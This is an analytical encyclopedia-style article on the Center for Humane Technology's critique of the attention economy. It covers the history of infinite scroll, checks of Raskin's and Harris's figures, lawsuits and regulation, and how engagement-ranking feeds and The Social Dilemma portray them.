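# The Center for Humane Technology's critique of social media and its later account of social media as "first contact" with AI

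## Harris, Raskin and the attention-economy argument

The Center for Humane Technology is a nonprofit organisation in San Francisco that campaigns to change the incentives behind widely used technology. Tristan Harris, Aza Raskin and Randima Fernando founded it in 2018. It focused first on social media, and its central claim was that companies competing for people's attention end up building products that exploit human weaknesses. Since 2023 Harris and Raskin have presented that history as a warning about artificial intelligence (AI). They call social media humanity's "first contact" with AI and say it did great damage even though the system was simple and only chose what people saw. The warning builds on the older argument about attention, most of which Harris had developed before the Center existed.

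### From Stanford to the 2013 presentation

Harris studied at Stanford University's Persuasive Technology Lab, where he learned the techniques he later attacked. The psychologist B. J. Fogg taught students there how to design products that change what their users do or believe, a practice called persuasive design. Harris and his project partner, Mike Krieger, who later co-founded Instagram, prototyped an app meant to relieve depression. According to Bosker's *The Binge Breaker* (2016), a profile of Harris in *The Atlantic*, Harris was troubled that only one of the course's ten sessions dealt with ethics. Fogg told Bosker that ethics ran through the whole curriculum.

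In 2007 Harris started Apture, a company whose software put explanatory pop-ups on news sites. In *Making Technology Less Manipulative*, a talk to Stanford students, Harris (2017) recalled that he had recruited a team of twelve with the promise of helping people learn, while customers such as *The Economist* paid to keep readers on their pages longer. He also said that Apture had used persuasive techniques, although a year earlier he had told Bosker that he avoided them. The discrepancy matters a little because so much of his case rests on what he saw as an insider. The two accounts agree on what the publishers wanted.

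Google bought Apture in 2011 and Harris joined the Gmail team. In February 2013 he sent about ten colleagues a slide presentation titled "A Call to Minimize Distraction & Respect Users' Attention"; Marsden's *Google’s Vision doc for digital wellbeing* reproduces the text. Harris listed five weaknesses that products can exploit. People misjudge how much time a click will take. They keep checking when rewards arrive unpredictably, as on a slot machine. They also fear missing something important, act without thinking when nothing slows them down, and make worse choices under stress. He paired each weakness with a design question. For example, he saw a notice that a friend has tagged a photo as really an invitation to spend the next twenty minutes on Facebook, and asked whether the design could help the user foresee that. He wanted fewer interruptions, messages gathered into digests by default,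 temptations made harder to reach, and a company team for design ethics like the one that had already standardised Google's visual style.

The presentation also contained an early version of the later economic argument. Harris wrote that successful products compete by exploiting these weaknesses, and that their makers therefore cannot stop without giving up growth. He concluded that change could come only from the top, from institutions large enough to set standards for millions of people.

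More than 5,000 Google employees had seen the slides by the time Bosker wrote. The slides led to a new job for Harris, studying how a company might influence people ethically, but few products changed. Chris Messina, then a designer at Google, remembered "a lot of head nods" before everyone went back to work. Harris left Google in December 2015.

### Time Well Spent and the product changes of 2018

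Harris called his campaign Time Well Spent. He developed it with James Williams and Joe Edelman and presented it in a 2014 talk. In 2016 he was its only employee and paid for it himself. At that stage he proposed largely voluntary remedies: a "Hippocratic oath" for software designers, a certificate modeled on organic food labels, and perhaps a $7-a-month version of Facebook that would serve its users instead of advertisers.

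Raskin came to the cause from interface design. He had worked at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, and had devised infinite scroll, which lets a page continue without end. His father, Jef Raskin, began the Macintosh project at Apple and later wrote *The Humane Interface*, which calls an interface humane if it responds to human needs and allows for human frailties. The younger Raskin took the word "humane" from that definition, whose mention of frailties fit well with Harris's list of five weaknesses.

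When Harris, Raskin and Fernando launched the Center in February 2018, they looked to device makers because, as Harris had explained at Stanford, Apple and Samsung do not depend on advertising as Facebook does, and they control the screen through which every app reaches its user. Scientific American's *Tech Dealers Now Trying to Save the Tech “Addicts” They’ve Created* noted that the founders did not expect to talk Facebook or YouTube out of a profitable business.

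Within months, Facebook, Google and Apple had all announced changes in the direction he wanted. Most accounts of the campaign understate how hard it is to establish the extent of his influence on these changes.

Facebook was the first to act. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg said the News Feed would favour posts from friends and family over material from publishers and brands, which Fortune's *Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Make Your Facebook Feed ‘More Meaningful’* (2018) reported as the start of a series of changes. He wanted time on Facebook to be "time well spent". This was Harris's slogan, and Harris had already addressed an internal meeting of Facebook designers, so the phrase almost certainly came from his campaign. It is less clear that the policy did, because a Facebook spokesperson had told Bosker in 2016 that the company aimed to improve the quality of the experience rather than increase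 time on the site, and by late 2017 Congress was also questioning the company about Russian propaganda.

Shinal, in *Mark Zuckerberg*, reported that use of Facebook had fallen by roughly 50 million hours a day, or five per cent. The drop followed changes in 2017, including a cut in viral videos, so it came before the January announcement. In evidence to British MPs, recorded in the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018), Harris credited the drop to Facebook's adoption of Time Well Spent. But he also made the sounder argument that a company cannot call itself a neutral platform if it can change how much people use it by redesigning its feed.

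Harris's campaign probably influenced Google's products, though nobody has shown that a particular feature exists because of him. Former employees told Newton, for *Google’s new focus on well-being started five years ago with this presentation*, that colleagues cited Harris's slides for years in internal fights over attention-grabbing features. The 2018 version of Android offered notification digests and a bedtime mode that turned the screen grey, both close to what he had asked for. But Newton also found that little direct action had followed the presentation and that other employees had argued for restraint too. Google would not comment on the presentation, and its *Technology for today’s world* credits research by the Android team without mentioning Harris.

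The evidence that Time Well Spent influenced Apple's Screen Time, announced that June, is even weaker and rests mainly on timing. Apple shareholders had separately written to the company about children and phone addiction. The Associated Press nonetheless said without qualification, in a 2019 interview published in the Sentinel Colorado, that Time Well Spent "eventually pushed" Apple and Google into building such tools.

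The tools also did less than Harris had called for. He had asked for digests by default, but YouTube made its daily digest optional. Dashboards and self-imposed time limits leave it to users to resist, and Harris had always said that the burden should not fall on them. He called Google's features "baby steps". Quartz's *Technology's "Time Well Spent" movement has lost its meaning* was harsher, concluding that a social movement had turned into a marketing strategy.

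### The race to the bottom of the brain stem

An attention economy is a market in which companies earn money, mostly from advertising, by capturing users' limited time and attention. Because that time is limited, Harris argues, any hour a service gains must come from something else. On PBS News Hour in January 2017, he cited the head of Netflix, who had named sleep among the company's competitors. Advertising gives each company a reason to seek more of users' time, since it earns more the longer they stay.

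Netflix fits the argument about advertising poorly, because its income at the time came from subscriptions. But Harris told the MPs that even a company that ignored advertising revenue would still measure itself by how many people came back each day, and would have to be engaging to bring them back. At Stanford he said that makers of meditation apps also need to create a habit. If he is right, advertising adds to the pressure to be engaging but isn't its only source, and charging $7 a month for Facebook would reduce the problem without ending it.

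In this argument, competition forces companies to pursue attention more aggressively. Harris asked the MPs to imagine a Facebook that was content with thirty minutes of each person's day. As new rivals competed for the same limited hours, its existing methods would stop holding those thirty minutes, and it would have to adopt stronger ones just to keep them. When Twitter displayed follower counts, Instagram did the same, and users of both had a reason to log in daily and check the number. A company that gives up such a feature on its own loses users to companies that keep it, even if all of them might prefer to give it up together.

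Harris calls the result a "race to the bottom of the brain stem". In testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee in June 2019, he described a descent that began with companies exploiting habit, for example by making refreshing a feed feel like pulling a slot machine's lever. They then exploited people's need for approval, through likes and followers, and later their self-image, through filters that beautify the face. After that, they competed on algorithms that predict what will keep each person watching. The anatomy is only a figure of speech, since the brain stem regulates breathing and heartbeat, and a teenager's worry about followers does not seem more primitive than the urge to check a phone. Harris seems to use "deeper" to mean harder to notice and harder to give up.

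Harris's claim that competition for scarce attention becomes a race to the bottom of the brain stem depends on a further premise, that exploiting a weakness wins attention more easily or reliably than offering something people would value on reflection. Without that premise, companies competing for the same evening could also try to make better things. Harris supports it with examples of features, and otherwise reasons from the structure of the market. When the chair of the British committee asked him in 2018 whether platforms steer people towards more extreme political material, he agreed, but said he had no specific evidence about what Facebook does and appealed to the "game theoretic situation". Asked how anyone could measure the harm, he called it a challenge and compared social media with sugar and tobacco. His argument is a fair account of a tendency, but it does not show how large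 the tendency is.

Harris blames business incentives rather than bad intentions. He told PBS that nobody on the Gmail team ever asked how to addict people to email. They asked whether a phone should buzz for each new message, and the resulting notifications interrupted dinners all over the world. In his view, Zuckerberg faces the same dilemma Harris faced at Apture, on a vastly larger scale. A founder sincerely believes in the mission, but the share price depends on attention. Harris advised the students to look at who is paying whom. By this reasoning, replacing executives would achieve little, because their successors would answer to the same investors. The Center still takes this position. In *The CHT Perspective*, it says it opposes "misaligned incentives" rather than technology. These are incentives that set a company's profit against the interests of users and society.

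Harris still holds the companies partly to blame. He told the MPs that Facebook's effects should have been obvious to it years earlier, and he called the failure a lapse of responsibility. Incentives explain how a firm full of decent people starts to cause damage, but a firm that knows about the damage and carries on is also making a choice.

### Choice, unequal power and fiduciary duty

The main early objection came from Nir Eyal, a consultant and the author of *Hooked*, a manual for building habit-forming products. Eyal accepted that companies owe help to people who are genuinely addicted. For everyone else, he told Bosker, social media feeds an appetite for entertainment as television and novels do, older generations always think the new medium is melting children's brains, and people adapt. In his view, telling designers not to use these techniques amounts to telling them not to make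 products fun. His argument implies that a competent adult who returns to an attractive product has not been coerced. Eyal had fitted a timer at home that cut off the internet at a set hour, and he took it as proof that "we are in control". The Week's *How Silicon Valley hooks us* set this remark against Harris's view that our choices are less free than we think.

Harris answers that a user with ordinary self-control is badly matched against hundreds of engineers who test what holds people's attention, and software that keeps a detailed record of what has worked on that user. Unlike a novelist, who cannot rewrite the next page for each reader, the software can predict what will keep a particular user from leaving and show that next.

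Harris tends to describe this as an inequality of knowledge, but his own evidence suggests that knowledge is the smaller part of it. He told PBS that experts in persuasion are as vulnerable as anyone else, and when his phone buzzed during the interview, he looked at it. If knowing the techniques gives no protection, warning labels and public education will not do much, and the inequality that matters is in who controls the design.

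His other reply doesn't depend on psychology. A fifteen-year-old may recognize how Snapchat manipulates her and want to quit, but if her friends arrange their evenings there, quitting cuts her off from them. Some teachers also set homework through Facebook. The freedom to leave is worth less when everyone else stays, even for the most strong-willed user, and Eyal's timer doesn't change that.

Harris bases a legal proposal on this imbalance. Platforms deal with their users under contract law, as if the two were equals. He wants the law to treat platforms as fiduciaries, which must act in the interest of those who depend on them, as lawyers and psychotherapists must. A lawyer who exploits a client's secrets cannot use the client's signature on a form as a defense. Harris compared Facebook to a priest who hears two billion confessions and whose whole business is selling access to the confession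 booth. Nobody would allow such a business, so he considered the advertising model "a no-go" for a company with this much power over its users. He repeated the proposal to the Senate a year later.

The analogy shows a real gap in the contract model, but it is less clear what the duty would require. A lawyer has one client with a definite case, while a platform has billions of users who want different things, including some who want exactly the feed that Harris thinks is bad for them. A court would need a standard for distinguishing a person's interests from what they click on. Harris had encountered this problem at Stanford, where the question in class was who is to say what would be good for someone else. A narrower duty, not to use what a company knows about a person against that person, would be easier to enforce, but it would leave much of the attention economy unchanged.

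### Reform by former insiders

Another criticism is that reform led by former insiders still leaves designers to decide what counts as time well spent. In 2013 Harris objected that a handful of designers at three companies, mostly white men aged 25 to 35 in San Francisco, shaped how millions of people spent their attention. He proposed that one of those companies use this power more considerately. After the Stanford talk, an audience member asked him why designers should keep perfecting the system instead of letting people design their own experience. Harris said the questioner was taking his comparison with magic too far, and returned to how easily minds can be manipulated.

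A writer for The Society Pages, an academic site, drew on Sarah Sharma's work on the politics of time to discuss the ideal user the slogan implies, someone "masterful and not entangled". Bosker had already pointed out that this kind of mastery is a luxury for the fairly well-off, who can afford to pay for software that others get free or to disconnect for days. Scientific American pointed out that some of the Center's members had already made fortunes from the kind of product they now criticised.

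Those fortunes do not make the diagnosis wrong, and people who built these systems know things about them that outsiders would struggle to learn. The criticism applies more strongly to the early remedies, the oath and the certificate, which would have asked designers to behave better but left them in charge. By 2018 Harris was also suggesting that outside experts review how feeds rank posts, and that new rules let people take their friends and messages to a rival service, as they can take a phone number to a new network. Those measures would take some power away from the designers.

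### *Your Undivided Attention*

Since 2019 the Center has made its case to the public mainly through a podcast, *Your Undivided Attention*, in which Harris and Raskin explain how technology companies' incentives shape behaviour and society, and look for alternatives. Guests have included the historian Yuval Noah Harari, Taiwan's digital minister Audrey Tang, the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, and Frances Haugen, who gave the hosts a long interview in 2021 soon after she revealed herself as the source of leaked Facebook documents. The Center counted ten million downloads by November of that year. From 2023 the podcast turned increasingly to AI. According to the Center's *Impact and Story*, AI developers work under incentives similar to those of social media.

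## Persuasive design and the case of infinite scroll

The persuasive design that Harris studied under Fogg is easy to confuse with usability, which aims only to help people do what they already want to do with less effort. A single change to an interface can serve both. Removing the button that loads the next batch of articles helps a reader find a particular article sooner, but it may also keep someone who is just browsing there for another half an hour. Infinite scroll began as this kind of usability improvement, so it tests Harris and Raskin's argument better than a feature built to trap people would.

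Persuasion also differs from deception, which works by giving people a false belief, as when an advertisement passes for a friend's post. A badge showing three unread messages may be accurate and still bring someone back to an app she had meant to avoid. Rules against misleading users therefore don't cover most of the techniques Harris criticizes.

"Addiction" is the hardest of these words to define. Deceptive Design's *Chapter 11*, by the designer Harry Brignull, paraphrases the criteria that American psychiatrists use to diagnose substance abuse, which include cravings, withdrawal, failed attempts to cut down, and neglect of work or family. Brignull thinks the list will look familiar to anyone who knows a compulsive gamer. It probably will, but resembling criteria written for drugs is not enough for a diagnosis. Raskin has described slipping away to the bathroom during dinner to scroll,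 and writing software to break what he called his addiction. He had a habit that he disliked and struggled to stop, which is enough for the case against the design but not for a medical claim.

### How the common techniques work

Much of the criticism starts from the unpredictable rewards on Harris's 2013 list, which psychologists call variable rewards. In 1938 the psychologist B. F. Skinner gave rats and pigeons a lever that released food. As Brignull recounts, the animals were more likely to keep pressing when they could not predict which press would release it. Someone who opens a social media app likewise finds a message from a friend on one visit and nothing of interest on the next, and the company gains extra visits in which to show advertisements. Facebook's "like" button made other people's approval another possible reward. According to The Guardian (2017), it also gave the company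 data about users' preferences that it could sell to advertisers. Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, said in 2017 that its inventors had understood they were exploiting a psychological weakness and "did it anyway".

Letters also arrive unpredictably, and nobody designed them to be addictive, but an app's designers control how often people can check it and how little effort checking takes. Pull-to-refresh is the usual example. The user drags the top of a list downwards, lets go, and waits a moment to see whether anything new appears. The World Economic Forum's *This is how technology turns us into addicts* (2018) traces the slot-machine comparison, which Harris also made to the Senate, to those seconds of anticipation. According to Longreads, Loren Brichter, who created the gesture at 24, never intended it to be addictive and saw the likeness to slot machines only in hindsight.

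Autoplay starts another video when the last one ends, unless the viewer intervenes. People tend to accept the default, so the company gains viewing time. A streak counts the consecutive days on which someone has used a product. Snapchat shows two friends how many days in a row they have exchanged pictures, and they lose the count if they miss a day. People hate to lose what they have built up, so the company gets a visit even on days when neither friend has anything to say.

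Messaging apps use reciprocity, the feeling of owing someone a response. WhatsApp shows senders whether a message has arrived and whether the recipient has read it. Recipients know the sender can see this, so they feel pressed to answer quickly. Each reply then brings the other person back to the app, which is work the company would otherwise have to do.

Natasha Dow Schüll, an anthropologist at New York University, has studied the features that social media apps share with video slot machines. She calls these features a kind of superglue, KQED reported in 2026. Brignull draws on her finding that many gamblers seek "the zone", a state of absorption in which they lose track of time and forget their worries. Casinos help keep gamblers in that state by leaving out windows and clocks. BBC Science Focus' *Trapped* compares this practice to the endless feed.

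### From numbered pages to an endless one

Search engines and news sites used to divide long lists into numbered pages. This caused little trouble for web searches, since people rarely looked past the first page, but people searching for images often went further. In *Ideas and Invention (and the story of Bing’s Image Search)*, Williams (2012) described how he and two Microsoft colleagues, Nick Craswell and Julie Farago, went through records of what users did in 2005. Users stayed on the first page for about 75 per cent of web queries but only 43 per cent of image queries. It took the first eight pages to account for 75 per cent of image queries. One person clicked through more than twenty pages, each with roughly twenty images, before choosing a picture of a chocolate cake.

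Infinite scroll removes the clicks by loading new items automatically. A small program in the web page tracks how far down the reader has scrolled. When the reader nears the bottom, the program requests the next batch of items from the server and adds them to the end of the page without reloading it. *New Design Patterns for the Web* (ignore the code, 2009) described this as "pretty simple to achieve" with the tools of the time. If the new items arrive early enough, the reader never sees the bottom.

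The bottom of a page is a stopping cue, a point that prompts people to decide whether to go on. With numbered pages, readers stop there unless they click to continue. Infinite scroll loads more items when the reader scrolls to the last one, so the reader has to choose to stop, with nothing on the screen to suggest a good moment. It also removes page numbers, which gave readers a rough measure of how much they had read. Raskin compares infinite scroll to a wine glass that refills while the drinker isn't looking.

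Web designers noticed the drawbacks of infinite scroll early. When the software company 37signals discussed it on its blog in July 2006, one commenter wrote that the pause at the bottom of a page could be useful because it makes people think about what they are really searching for. Others complained that they could no longer find their way back to something they had seen. Another thought the technique suited endless material, such as news, but not material that was merely long.

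Companies that tried infinite scroll had mixed results. Microsoft said that people using its Live.com search engine looked at more results once the "next page" link was gone. *The User Condition 02*, a chronology of web interfaces from the Institute of Network Cultures, quotes the promise made for a popular 2008 infinite scroll plug-in, that sites would retain their users "far better". But Etsy, an online marketplace, spent months building infinite scroll for its search listings and found that engagement fell. Shoppers comparing products may need landmarks more than people reading the news do. So removing the stopping cue does not hold everyone's attention, and it probably works best on people who had no definite reason to stop.

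### Who invented infinite scroll

Raskin devised a version of infinite scroll in 2006, and journalists usually call him its inventor, but at least two teams had devised versions before him. In June 2005 Bill Scott announced Rico LiveGrid, a tool that let people scroll through a large table while the browser fetched the rows they needed. Scott's team had been working at Sabre on an application that had to list tens of thousands of flights. In his announcement, *Death to Paging!* (Looks Good Works Well, 2005), Scott proposed replacing the "next page" button across the web.

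The Microsoft team built its image search in the same year. The company applied for a patent on 14 February 2006, and the granted patent, *Object search ui and dragging object results* (Farago, Williams and colleagues, 2010), refers to an "infinite scroll component". Wikipedia's *Infinite scrolling* dates the public release to 8 March 2006.

Raskin's company, Humanized, came next. It published its post on the subject on 25 April 2006, judging by a surviving link on the programmer Evert Pot's blog. Humanized's news reader had a feature called Humanized History, which added more stories whenever the user neared the bottom. In the 37signals post, *No more “more” pages?*, Matt (2006) credited the argument for it to Raskin's colleague Atul Varma. In the discussion below the post, Raskin wrote that people had pointed Humanized to Live.com only after it had come up with its own reader, and he criticised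 Microsoft's version as a poor implementation of a similar concept.

That makes him an independent inventor, but his version differed from the earlier ones. LiveGrid's scrollbar showed how much data there was and where the user was in it. Microsoft's patent also promised "an accurate sense of position", and its image search stopped at 1,000 pictures. Humanized History used the browser's ordinary scrollbar, which jumped each time new stories arrived, so what looked like the end turned out to be the middle. The 37signals post said this made the scrollbar "a liar". Today's social media feeds resemble Raskin's version more than Scott's, although Facebook and Twitter could have arrived at the same design without him.

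### Raskin's regret and his estimates

In a 2019 interview that Brignull quotes, Raskin said he regretted that he "didn't think more about how this thing would be used". He added that, as a designer, he knew that if he removed the stopping cue, "I can make you do what I want you to do". In a tweet on 11 June 2019, reproduced in Opal's *Infinite scroll is a lot more than just a simple UX design*, he drew the lesson that optimising for ease of use "does not mean best for the user or humanity". This view broke with his training, which counted a choice the user does not care about as the designer's failure.

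Raskin has since said that he was blind to how companies would use the technique. In NPR's *Why infinite scroll's inventor wants to kill his creation* (April 2026), he said he had recommended it to Twitter, Google and others simply as a more efficient interface, and that "incentives eat intentions". The record from the time only partly supports him. Humanized's 2006 post objected to page breaks partly because they gave readers "the opportunity to leave the site", which many then did. Two years later, the summary of a conference talk by Raskin, in *Don't Make Me Click*, advised that with few clicks and choices "more people stay and use your site". He understood that the design kept people on a page, but he seems to have missed that staying could be bad for them, and how far companies would take the technique when they earned more the longer people stayed.

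Raskin has also tried to quantify the damage. Morris (2026), in *Newsletter*, repeats the best-known version of his estimate, that infinite scroll wastes 200,000 human lifetimes every day. This figure cannot be right, because everyone alive would have to scroll for about 17 hours a day to reach it. An 80-year life contains about 701,000 hours, so 200,000 lifetimes come to about 140 billion hours, shared among some 8.2 billion people.

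Johann Hari's book *Stolen Focus* (2022) gives the reasoning behind the number. Raskin assumed that infinite scroll makes people spend 50 per cent more time on sites such as Twitter, and counted only the extra time. That extra time would be a third of the total, so if it came to 140 billion hours a day, the total would be 420 billion, more than twice the hours that everyone on Earth has in a day.

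In Masters of Scale's *I regret it* in 2026, Raskin put the waste at "something like" half a million lifetimes a month, a twelfth of the earlier rate, though he said he didn't remember the exact number. That is about 11.5 billion hours a day, or a little over two hours per user if roughly 5.5 billion people use social media. One guess is that someone wrote "day" for "month" in the earlier figure, since 200,000 lifetimes a month would be about 50 minutes a day per user, which is believable.

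The lower figure is possible only as an estimate of all the time people spend on social media. Treating that total as time wasted by infinite scroll counts a message from a sister, the news and a video on fixing a tap as waste. It also includes hours that people would otherwise have spent clicking from page to page. A fair estimate would include only the time people would not have spent if the page had ended, minus any they were glad to have spent.

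### Evidence on self-control

*Digital Addiction* (2022), by the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, came closer to measuring unwanted use through a randomised experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users. Some participants were offered money for three weeks to cut their use of social media and a few other time-consuming apps. They cut it by nearly an hour a day and kept using the apps less after the payments stopped, which suggests that earlier use had been increasing later use. Other participants received a tool for setting daily limits on their own phones. Setting limits was optional, but use in this group still fell by about 16 per cent.

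People who were content with how much they scrolled would have had no reason to limit themselves. The experiment suggests that people use timers because they expect to overdo it otherwise, whereas Eyal offered his internet timer as proof that people are in control. Allcott and colleagues used these results and an economic model of habit to estimate that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use.

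If that share held everywhere, people would rather not have spent about 40 minutes of Raskin's two hours, or some 155,000 lifetimes a month. The estimate is rough because it applies a model fitted to American volunteers to the whole world. The experiment also didn't change the feed itself, so it can't separate the effect of infinite scroll from the effects of notifications, streaks or having friends online. But it supports a moderate version of Raskin's complaint. People seem to want most of the time they spend on social media, but would rather not spend a substantial minority of it.

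### Legislators, juries and regulators

US Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri took up the complaint in 2019, when he proposed the Social Media Addiction Reduction Technology Act. The bill would have banned infinite scroll and autoplay by name, along with the removal of "natural stopping points". Congress did not pass it.

Lawsuits were more successful. In March 2026 a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and Google negligent for designing apps such as Instagram and YouTube to be addictive and harmful to children's mental health, and awarded $6 million. That same week a jury in Santa Fe, New Mexico, found that Meta was harming children's mental health and safety, and awarded $375 million. Section 230, an American law, protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so the plaintiffs sued over the design of the apps instead of their content.

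Infinite scroll was part of the evidence, and Raskin explained to the New Mexico jury how it removes the stopping cue. He told NPR that internal memos and emails showed executives knew what they were doing and continued. But the jurors judged whole products and the companies' conduct, so the awards are weak evidence of how much harm infinite scroll does by itself. Meta and Google said they would appeal. They argue that no clinical diagnosis of social media addiction exists and that nobody can trace a person's mental health to a single app. They are right about the diagnosis, though a design can be negligent without causing a recognised disorder. Thousands of similar suits were pending that April.

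In February 2026 the European Commission issued a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breached the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. The Commission cited infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommendations, and suggested that TikTok might have to disable infinite scroll over time. TikTok rejected the finding.

Raskin similarly wants a click between pages, no autoplay, and perhaps a feed that loads a little more slowly the longer someone scrolls. When NPR suggested that this would be a nanny state ordering companies to make their products worse, he compared the changes to seat belts. The comparison overstates the evidence for his proposal. Crash tests and accident records show what a seat belt does, but there is no comparable body of evidence on how much a "next page" button would help. Still, the button would have little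 downside, and anyone who wanted to keep reading could press it.

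## Engagement ranking, "human downgrading" and The Social Dilemma

Raskin's click between pages would limit how much of a feed people see, but it would not change which posts come first. Software called a ranking system sets that order by predicting how a user will respond to each available item. By 2019, many of the most serious harms Harris described came from ranking rather than from buttons and badges.

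### How a ranking system orders a feed

The system starts with a pool of posts from accounts the user follows and, often, from strangers. For each post, it estimates the probability that the user will click, comment, share or take some other action. It multiplies each probability by a weight that the company sets according to how much it values that action, then adds up the results. The posts with the highest totals go to the top.

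Suppose a company gives a click a weight of 1 and a comment a weight of 10, and has two posts to rank. One is a provocative remark about politics. The system predicts a 30 per cent chance that the user will click on it and a 10 per cent chance that she will comment, so the post scores 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.3. The other is a friend's news about a new job, with chances of 40 per cent and 2 per cent. It scores 0.4 × 1 + 0.02 × 10 = 0.6, so the provocative post goes first, even though the user is more likely to click on her friend's news and, on reflection, would rather have read it. The order depends on the weight given to comments. With these probabilities, the provocative post ranks first whenever a comment counts for more than 1.25 clicks.

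Real weights have been more lopsided than that. *What can we learn from Twitter’s open source algorithm*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, discusses a note in the code that Twitter published in 2023. If the note was accurate, a reply counted as much as 27 retweets or 54 likes, and a reply that the tweet's author answered counted as much as 75 retweets. Twitter, now called X, released new code in January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X’s algorithm source code drops* (2026). The method is still broadly the same. X describes a model that predicts engagement probabilities for each post and combines them into a weighted score.

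Such a score is a proxy objective, a measurable target that a system optimises in place of what people care about. A company cannot observe whether a post was worth reading, so it counts clicks and comments instead. This often works, because people are glad to have seen many of the things they click on. In *‘Lately, my algorithm is trash’* (Mineo, 2026), the Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein says he likes recommendation algorithms because they show him new books in his field and spare him hockey and Beethoven. He objects when they exploit people's ignorance or biases. The weighted sum does not distinguish between these cases, since an angry comment adds as much to it as a congratulatory one.

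### The "voodoo doll"

Harris calls the model behind these predictions, which consists of four percentages in the example above, a "voodoo doll" of the user. In *Humane*, a 2019 talk that launched the Center's new agenda, he compared each click and like to a nail clipping that makes the doll more like the user. When someone presses play on YouTube, the company tests videos on the doll to find the one that will keep them there longest.

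The image conveys well that a company can predict people without understanding them, partly by comparing them with other users. It also explains why feeds differ. In Chicago Booth Review's *Two Billion 'Truman Shows'* (2018), Harris pointed out that two people with the same 200 friends will see different posts, because the system ranks posts by what has engaged each person before. The title refers to a film about a man who doesn't know his whole life is a staged television programme.

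But a ranking system has much less control over a user than a voodoo doll gives its holder over the victim. If the system predicts a 10 per cent chance that a user will comment on a post, the user will probably not comment. The system makes money by guessing a little better than chance over billions of posts, which falls well short of what Harris, in the talk, called "completely out-predicting human nature".

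### Human downgrading in the 2019 talk and testimony

In *Technology is Downgrading Humanity*, the Center for Humane Technology used the term "human downgrading" for a set of linked harms, including addiction, isolation, outrage, false belief and polarisation. It attributed them all to the race for attention, which it blamed on advertising. It called the result an existential threat and "the global climate change of culture", but said that only about 1,000 people would have to change their work to stop it.

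Human downgrading combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- Ranking favours extreme material. Harris pictured YouTube as a spectrum running from calm science programmes to "crazytown", and said that a company seeking more viewing will always tilt people towards crazytown. He said YouTube had recommended anorexia videos to girls who watched dieting videos.
- This material changes what people believe and how they feel. Harris blamed social media for conspiracy theories and for depression among teenage girls.
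- The harms reinforce one another. Harris told the Senate that people with shorter attention spans can exchange only simple messages about complicated subjects, which divides them further, and that isolation leaves them more open to conspiracy theories.

Some of his figures do not hold up well. He told the Senate that high depressive symptoms among girls aged 13 to 18 had risen by 170 per cent between 2010 and 2017, after nearly two decades of decline. But the graph in his talk, which he credited to the psychologist Jean Twenge, showed 17 per cent in 1991 and 20 or 21 per cent in 2013, which is not a decline. A rise of 170 per cent from anywhere in that range would have left about half of girls with high depressive symptoms. Perhaps he meant that the rate had reached 170 per cent of its earlier level, a rise of 70 per cent, which would still be alarming.

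Harris also said that recommendations drive 70 per cent of viewing on YouTube. His written testimony supported this with a remark by Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, about "what our recommendation engines are putting in front of you". In the talk, he had used the same remark to explain a different figure, that people watched for more than an hour a day on their phones. Even if 70 per cent is right, it includes every recommended video that someone was glad to find, such as the next lecture in a course. It does not measure how much people would have watched without recommendations, let alone support his conclusion to the senators that algorithms had "taken control of two billion people's thoughts".

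In a third comparison, Harris said YouTube had recommended the conspiracy broadcaster Alex Jones 15 billion times, more than the combined traffic of four major news organisations. This compares recommendations, which are links that viewers may ignore, with visits.

### *The Social Dilemma*

Jeff Orlowski's film *The Social Dilemma* brought these arguments to a mass audience. It opened at the Sundance festival in January 2020 and reached Netflix that September. Harris, Raskin and other former insiders explain how companies use personal data to predict and influence behaviour. Between the interviews, actors play a fictional family. Ben, a teenager, promises his mother he will stay off his phone for a week. Three artificial intelligences, responsible for engagement, growth and advertising, watch a model of him from a control room. They get him back on his phone with a notification about his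 ex's new relationship, then feed him political videos until he joins an extremist movement and the police detain him at a rally.

The same actor plays all three intelligences, in scenes that dramatize the voodoo doll metaphor. The scenes make prediction easy to follow, but they also portray the software as having intentions and understanding heartbreak. A weighted sum of probabilities has no intentions or understanding of heartbreak, and doesn't need them to work.

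Wiblin and Harris (2020) report in *Tristan Harris on the need to change the incentives of social media* that 38 million households watched *The Social Dilemma* in its first 28 days. Facebook objected that the film made social media a scapegoat for "difficult and complex societal problems". Facebook had an interest in saying this, but some independent critics also complained that the film treated technology as the sole cause of harm and ignored scholars who had studied the subject for years. The psychologist Christopher Ferguson titled his critique *How The Social Dilemma Got Social Media Mostly Wrong*.

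Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Harris for the *80,000 Hours Podcast* that December, sympathised with the film's conclusions but found its arguments less convincing. He worried that Harris was comparing social media with an ideal world, when tabloids had sold sensational news for centuries, television had used cliffhangers to hold viewers, and people had always made friends who shared their politics. Harris replied that some earlier panics had been partly right, since television did isolate people, and that small design choices matter more when they reach three billion users. He also cited Facebook research, leaked to the *Wall Street Journal*, that attributed 64 per cent of extremist group joins to the company's recommendations. This is better evidence than most of what the film offers, although it doesn't show how many of those people would have found such groups anyway.

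Harris himself pointed out that some of the film's examples were out of date. A search for the moon landing, for instance, no longer led to flat-Earth videos. He said that he and others had recorded most of their interviews in early 2018, and that YouTube had since cut its recommendations of conspiracy theories and similar material by 70 to 80 per cent. He asked why YouTube would have done this if there had been no problem, and the change does suggest that there had been one. But the slow production only partly excuses the film, because Harris had told his 2019 audience, more than a year before the film reached Netflix, that YouTube had fixed the flat-Earth, anorexia and anti-vaccine recommendations.

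Harris's broader answer was that companies change their algorithms every few weeks, so critics should "zoom out" and look at where the incentives lead. This is a reasonable way to choose what to study, but it defends the theory too easily, because Harris can count every bad result as confirmation and every improvement as a success for his campaign.

### Does ranking favour hostile posts?

Harris told the Senate that each word of moral outrage in a tweet raises its retweet rate by 17 per cent. The Center's document describes the finding more accurately as one about "moral-emotional" words, a wider category. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) notes that attempts to replicate the finding had mixed results, and that such studies cannot separate the effect of ranking from users' choices about whom to follow.

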